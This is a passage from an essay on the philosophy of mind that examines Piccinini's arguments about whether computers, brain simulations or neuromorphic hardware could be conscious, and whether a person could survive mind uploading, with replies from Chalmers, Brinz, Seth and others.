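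Scientists can sometimes show that an unknown cause exists before they identify it. In the 1890s, botanists found that sap from diseased tobacco plants remained infectious after passing through filters that stopped bacteria, which was evidence of a different cause long before anyone saw a virus. Piccinini has no comparable evidence, such as a case in which all the brain's computations were present and consciousness was absent. The objection does not defeat his argument that functionalism leaves room for a noncomputational function, since that argument does not depend on naming one. But until somebody identifies such a function, we cannot use his theory to determine which machines are conscious, and it is hard to see what experiment could count against it.

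In *Implementing artificial consciousness* (2024), Leonard Dung and Luke Kersten go further and use Piccinini's own account of computation to defend the possibility of conscious computers. They respond mainly to the philosopher Derek Shiller, who imagines a huge brain whose neurons fire in apparently arbitrary patterns, and a spreadsheet of rules for reinterpreting those patterns to match the activity of a human brain. It seems wrong to call the huge brain conscious just because the spreadsheet exists, and Shiller proposes strict conditions on computing systems that would exclude both that brain and ordinary computers.

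Dung and Kersten reply that the mechanistic account explains what is right about such intuitions without excluding ordinary computers. On that account, a system computes only if its physical components carry out the computation; fitting a computational description is not enough. A laptop meets this condition. Our sense that consciousness takes more than fitting a description is therefore compatible with the view that consciousness is computation.

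This removes one motive for doubting that computers could be conscious, but it does not undermine Piccinini's appeal to qualities. Dung and Kersten also acknowledge that they say little to rule out views on which consciousness depends on biological functions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds one such view, proposes specific functions, such as metabolism and the synchronization of activity across the whole system, while Piccinini does not.

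### Whether consciousness requires life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

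On Piccinini's view, a nonliving device would be conscious if it had the right causal powers and qualities. Seth's position gives researchers more to investigate, but it faces an objection that Piccinini's avoids. Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, some nonliving machines might have them too, and Seth's position would move closer to Piccinini's.

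A classification by Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, helps to show how much Piccinini is claiming. They sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithms or its physical makeup. They also distinguish three degrees of force:

1. Consciousness depends on something other than computation, or on something in addition to it, but a digital system might still have it.
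2. A digital system would face serious practical obstacles to having the right structure.
3. A digital system could not possibly have the right structure.

Noncomputational functionalism is an objection about physical makeup, and by itself it has only the first degree of force. Piccinini's doubts about current technology are closer to the second degree, because they rest on the point that we don't know how to build the right kind of device. He does not argue for an objection of the third degree.

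Campero and colleagues list Piccinini among those who endorse a conception of computational functionalism that concerns algorithms and not just inputs and outputs. This fits his account of computation, but he does not accept that computation suffices for consciousness. His claim that neural computation is not digital raises a separate objection about algorithms. Even if consciousness were entirely computational, it might require the kind of computation that brains perform, which a digital computer might only be able to describe and not carry out.

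## Simulated brains, artificial brains and mind uploading

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer, usually as a way to avoid death. Companies already offer to freeze people's brains so that someone can upload their minds later. In *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, Piccinini applies his views on computation and consciousness to this idea, which depends on three assumptions:

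1. Engineers can build a faithful enough simulation of a person's brain.
2. The simulation would be conscious.
3. The person would survive as the simulation.

He considers the first two assumptions implausible and the third false.

The word "uploading" suggests copying a file, as if the mind were literally a program stored in the brain. Piccinini says virtually nobody believes this. Supporters of uploading usually hold a looser view, that the mind is the computational organization of the brain's networks. They therefore propose either *brain simulation*, in which a program on an ordinary computer produces successive approximate descriptions of what a brain does, or *brain replacement*, in which surgeons swap parts of the brain for artificial devices until no original part is left.

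### Exact and approximate simulation

In Piccinini's first notion of simulation, one digital computation exactly reproduces another. For example, a laptop can run a program that imitates a 1980s game console. Because both machines are digital, the laptop can encode each state of the console as a string of digits and compute exactly which state comes next. Given the same starting state and button presses, it reaches the same result as the console.

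His second notion covers ordinary physical systems, such as the weather. Scientists describe the system with equations, and a computer solves them approximately, in small steps. Suppose a neuron's voltage is 10 millivolts above its resting level, and this gap shrinks at a rate of one-tenth of its current size per millisecond. A program that updates the gap every millisecond gets 9 millivolts after one millisecond and 8.1 after two. The correct value after two is about 8.19, because the real gap shrinks continuously. Updating twice as often gives 8.15, which is closer.

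If brains were digital, an exact simulation would be possible in principle. Piccinini argues that neural signals are generally not digital, so a brain simulation can only be approximate.

### Whether a simulation performs the brain's computations

Piccinini also claims that a brain simulation "merely represents" the brain's computations and does not perform them. But a simulated calculator does add, even though a simulated storm does not make anything wet. Since he holds that computation is medium independent, it is not obvious why a simulated brain should be more like the storm than the calculator.

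Piccinini's best defense is that medium independence lets the material of a computer change, but not the type of vehicle it operates on. Brains transform the rates and timings of spikes, while an ordinary computer transforms strings of digits that stand for those rates and timings, so by his definition they perform different computations. The simulated calculator, by contrast, really adds, because it and the laptop running it both operate on digits.

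In *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, Johannes Brinz (2026) develops a similar distinction. A computer model of a forest fire simulates the fire, but a board covered with matches that set each other alight duplicates it, at least in the respects the model covers, because real heat spreads from one match to the next. A system that duplicates a computation can be made of any material, but each quantity in the computation must correspond to a measurable property that rises and falls in proportion to it, and the system's parts must affect each other in the pattern the computation requires.

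An ordinary computer fails the first condition because of how it stores numbers. In a common 32-bit format, the number 1 is stored with seven bits set to 1, and the number 2 with only one. When a simulated neuron's activity doubles from 1 to 2, no voltage in the memory doubles. The computer fails the second condition because the memory cells for two connected neurons are in no closer causal contact than the cells for two unconnected ones.

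One could object that the number represented by the computer's bits does double. Brinz replies that this number depends on a coding convention, whereas a room's temperature is the same whether we measure it in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Piccinini can't easily use this reply, because he decides what kind of signal a system uses by looking at what the rest of the system responds to. A chip's multiplication circuits process those bits as a 2 whatever anyone calls them, so the convention is built into the machine.

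There is also a tension with Piccinini's later work. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) quotes Anderson and Piccinini as writing that artificial neural networks can implement "the same or similar enough computations" as brains. Nearly all such networks run on ordinary digital chips. If the networks perform the brain's computations, a detailed brain simulation on the same chips should too. But if they only describe those computations, their success is weaker evidence that neural computation is medium independent.

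Whether a program performs a neural computation depends on what we count as part of the computation. If only the relation between inputs and outputs counts, a good simulation approximately performs the computation. On Piccinini's account, the type of signal and the organization of the parts also count, so the program also needs suitable hardware.

### How hard it would be to copy a brain

Piccinini argues that uploading requires "precise functional equivalence". The copy would have to think, feel and change over time just as the original person would. The usual proposal is to freeze the brain, cut it into thin slices, map the neurons and their connections, and simulate the result.

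Freezing a brain destroys information about its activity, and nobody can fully recover that information from the wiring. Piccinini cites work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder and colleagues on a circuit of 30 neurons in the stomachs of crustaceans. The circuit is wired the same way in different animals, but its behavior varies between them. Even a single circuit's behavior can vary, depending on chemicals called neuromodulators. Scanning the living brain first would not solve the problem, because current scanners can't pick out individual neurons, and recording from neurons directly is too invasive to use on a whole human brain.

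Mapping would also introduce errors. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so a map that was 99.99% accurate would still get ten million of them wrong, along with tens of billions of connections. Even a nearly perfect simulation would drift from the original, because tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially in systems like the brain.

These arguments show that an exact copy is out of reach, but a person may not need one to survive. People remain themselves after losing neurons to a concussion, and after drinking a cup of coffee, even though it changes the course of their brain activity. Piccinini notes that some of the variation between the crustacean circuits makes little difference to how well they work. Survival depends on how large an error a copy can contain and still preserve the personality, which none of his figures measure.

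Piccinini calculates that replacing a brain's neurons at one per second would take more than 3,000 years. He adds that replacing several in one operation would take longer, since each has thousands of connections, and that so much surgery would badly damage the brain. His calculation assumes that neurons are replaced one after another. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers imagines tiny robots that each attach to a neuron, learn to imitate it and then take over its function. A million robots, each replacing one neuron per second, would finish in about 28 hours. The obstacle would then be that nobody can build such robots, rather than the number of neurons.

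Most of these difficulties concern copying a particular person. Someone building a new artificial mind would not need to preserve a frozen brain's activity, map every neuron correctly, match anyone's future behavior or operate on a patient.

Piccinini's other arguments apply more widely. Nobody knows how the human brain produces abilities such as language, partly because scientists cannot ethically perform on people the invasive experiments they perform on rats and monkeys. Some supporters of uploading, such as Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, propose to get around this by simulating every known detail. Piccinini answers that scientists must know which details matter before they can measure them, and that they do not fully understand even the role of glial cells, which outnumber neurons in the cortex. He also expects limits on computing power, since transistors cannot keep shrinking.

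Our limited understanding of the brain is a serious obstacle to simulating one, but less of one to building a different kind of mind. Engineers can train a neural network to perform a task without knowing how brains perform it or fully understanding how the network does. Piccinini's prediction that uploading will probably remain unfeasible "forever" is stronger than his evidence, much of which concerns the limits of present methods.

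### What each theory of consciousness implies

Piccinini next supposes that engineers have overcome these problems and asks whether the result would be conscious. His answer depends on which of the five positions on consciousness he considers is true.

| Theory | Brain simulation | Brain replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Computational functionalism | Probably conscious only if it runs on hardware that mimics neural circuits | Plausibly conscious |
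| Noncomputational functionalism | Not conscious | A genuine replacement would plausibly be conscious, but nobody knows how to build one |
| Reductive structuralism | Not conscious | Same as above |
| Nonreductive structuralism | Not conscious | Same as above |
| Epiphenomenalist property dualism | Conscious on hardware that mimics neural circuits if consciousness arises from computation; otherwise not conscious | Likely conscious, but nobody knows how to build one if consciousness arises from something other than computation |

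A "genuine" replacement reproduces whichever of the brain's functions and physical qualities consciousness depends on, so it would be conscious almost by definition. Supporters of uploading have in mind replacements that extend current digital technology, which would be enough only if consciousness depends on computation alone.

The verdicts on simulation are also less independent than they might appear in the table, because most of them follow from the assumption that consciousness requires something other than computation. Computational functionalists do not share that assumption, and for them the dispute is about whether a simulation really performs the brain's computations.

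### Hardware that mimics neural circuits

Piccinini makes an exception for simulations on neuromorphic hardware, whose physical parts affect one another much as neurons do. He thinks such a system might perform the brain's computations rather than just represent them. If consciousness were a matter of computation, the system could be conscious. He considers such a system closer to a brain replacement, built all at once and outside the body, than to an ordinary simulation.

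Some of this hardware already exists on a small scale. According to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, engineers built a silicon circuit in 1991 that responded to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a cortical neuron. More recent chips use memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. This resistance can play the role of the strength of a connection between neurons, rising or falling in proportion to it. Brinz concludes that analog chips with memristors could duplicate simple neural computations. Some digital chips are also called "neuromorphic", but they would not meet his conditions.

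Duplicating a simple neural computation need not create a mind. In one of Brinz's examples, a tiny neural network made of wooden levers, strings and pulleys meets his conditions, while a graphics chip running the same network does not. Whether duplicating a brain's computations would produce consciousness depends on whether the duplicated model includes everything consciousness requires.

Piccinini and Brinz are editing a special issue of the journal *Philosophy of AI* on the philosophy of neuromorphic AI, which Piccinini's 2025 CV lists as in preparation. In the call for papers, Brinz's *CfP Special Issue on the Philosophy of Neuromorphic AI* (2024), the editors invite work on whether neuromorphic chips are more likely than conventional ones to support artificial consciousness, and whether such chips let scientists build neural networks instead of simulating them.

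Three of the announced contributors have written about how computers differ from brains. In *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (2026), Derek Shiller examines what he calls "enbrainment", the extent to which each major part of a system's thinking has its own dedicated hardware. Brains have it to a considerable degree, since the visual cortex keeps processing vision for years. Ordinary computers lack it because the same circuits do many unrelated jobs, and different parts of a chatbot's answer may come from different processors. Shiller suggests that some versions of functionalism might require enbrainment for consciousness, and that neuromorphic designs could provide more of it. Wanja Wiese emphasizes the separation of memory and processing in computers, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Can Consciousness Exist in a Computer Simulation?* (2024).

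Chirimuuta, who objects to medium independence because brains have to save energy, also doubts that chips could match the brain without becoming much more like living tissue. Neuromorphic chips copy the brain's electrical signals but leave out most of its chemical ones, and simulating the chemistry at full scale would take an impractical amount of computing power. If Chirimuuta is right, Piccinini's exception might apply only to devices made of something close to neurons. But neuroscientists still disagree about how much of this chemical detail a model of cognition can omit.

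### Whether the person would survive

Piccinini argues that even if the simulation were conscious, it would be someone else. He relies on a principle he calls Survival Solitude, according to which a mind survives a process only if there can be at most one survivor afterward.

Piccinini compares uploading to photocopying a sheet of paper. A photocopier can make many copies, and none of them is the original. Shredding the original would not change this, because no copy would have a better claim than the others to be the original. Even a single copy would not be the original, because the machine could have made more. A computer could likewise run any number of simulations of your brain, so none of them would be you.

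The photocopier example assumes that a person is a particular thing, like a sheet of paper, and not a pattern, like the text printed on it. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book can have many copies. The example will not persuade someone who accepts that consequence.

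The philosopher Derek Parfit and others have discussed cases in which one mind seems to split into two. When surgeons cut the main bundle of fibers connecting the brain's hemispheres, each hemisphere can become unaware of what the other is thinking. If both resulting minds are survivors of the original, Survival Solitude is false. Piccinini replies that the hemispheres remain partly connected and that each continues only about half of the original mind. He adds that splitting a brain preserves living tissue, unlike simulating or replacing it.

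Piccinini's point about half a mind is not entirely convincing. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and we don't conclude that the patient has stopped existing. If one hemisphere is enough for survival, it is harder to explain why two separated hemispheres could not both be survivors. Parfit also argued that what matters is the right kind of continuation, whether or not the result is strictly the same person. On that view, a copy might be nearly as good as survival even if Piccinini's principle is true.

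Brain replacement passes Piccinini's test because each new part joins the one brain that is already there. Chalmers bases his case for uploading on this kind of process. He first argues that a functional copy would be conscious, for the same reason he thinks consciousness would not fade as chips replaced neurons. He then imagines surgeons replacing 1% of a man's brain each month. It seems natural to say that the man survives each replacement, so he is still there after 100 months, when his brain is entirely artificial. Chalmers reasons that if the man would also survive a version that took hours or seconds, it is a small step to say that he would survive having his whole brain scanned, destroyed and rebuilt at once.

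Chalmers recognizes an opposing argument that if a scan left the man's brain intact, the copy would seem to be a different person, and it is hard to see how destroying the brain would turn the copy into him. Chalmers leaves the general question open but says he would be happy to upload himself gradually. Piccinini can accept the gradual case and reject the last step, because the two cases differ in more than speed. Gradual replacement keeps a single working brain throughout, while a scan produces information from which anyone could build many brains.

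But gradual replacement may not pass Piccinini's test either. Suppose the surgeons kept all the tissue they removed and later reassembled the original brain, as in the ship of Theseus puzzle. Two candidates for survival would then exist, one with an unbroken history and the other with all the original parts. Piccinini could say that only the first survives, but he would need a reason to prefer continuity to original material. If both have a good claim, Survival Solitude rules out gradual replacement, the one form of uploading he thinks a person might survive.
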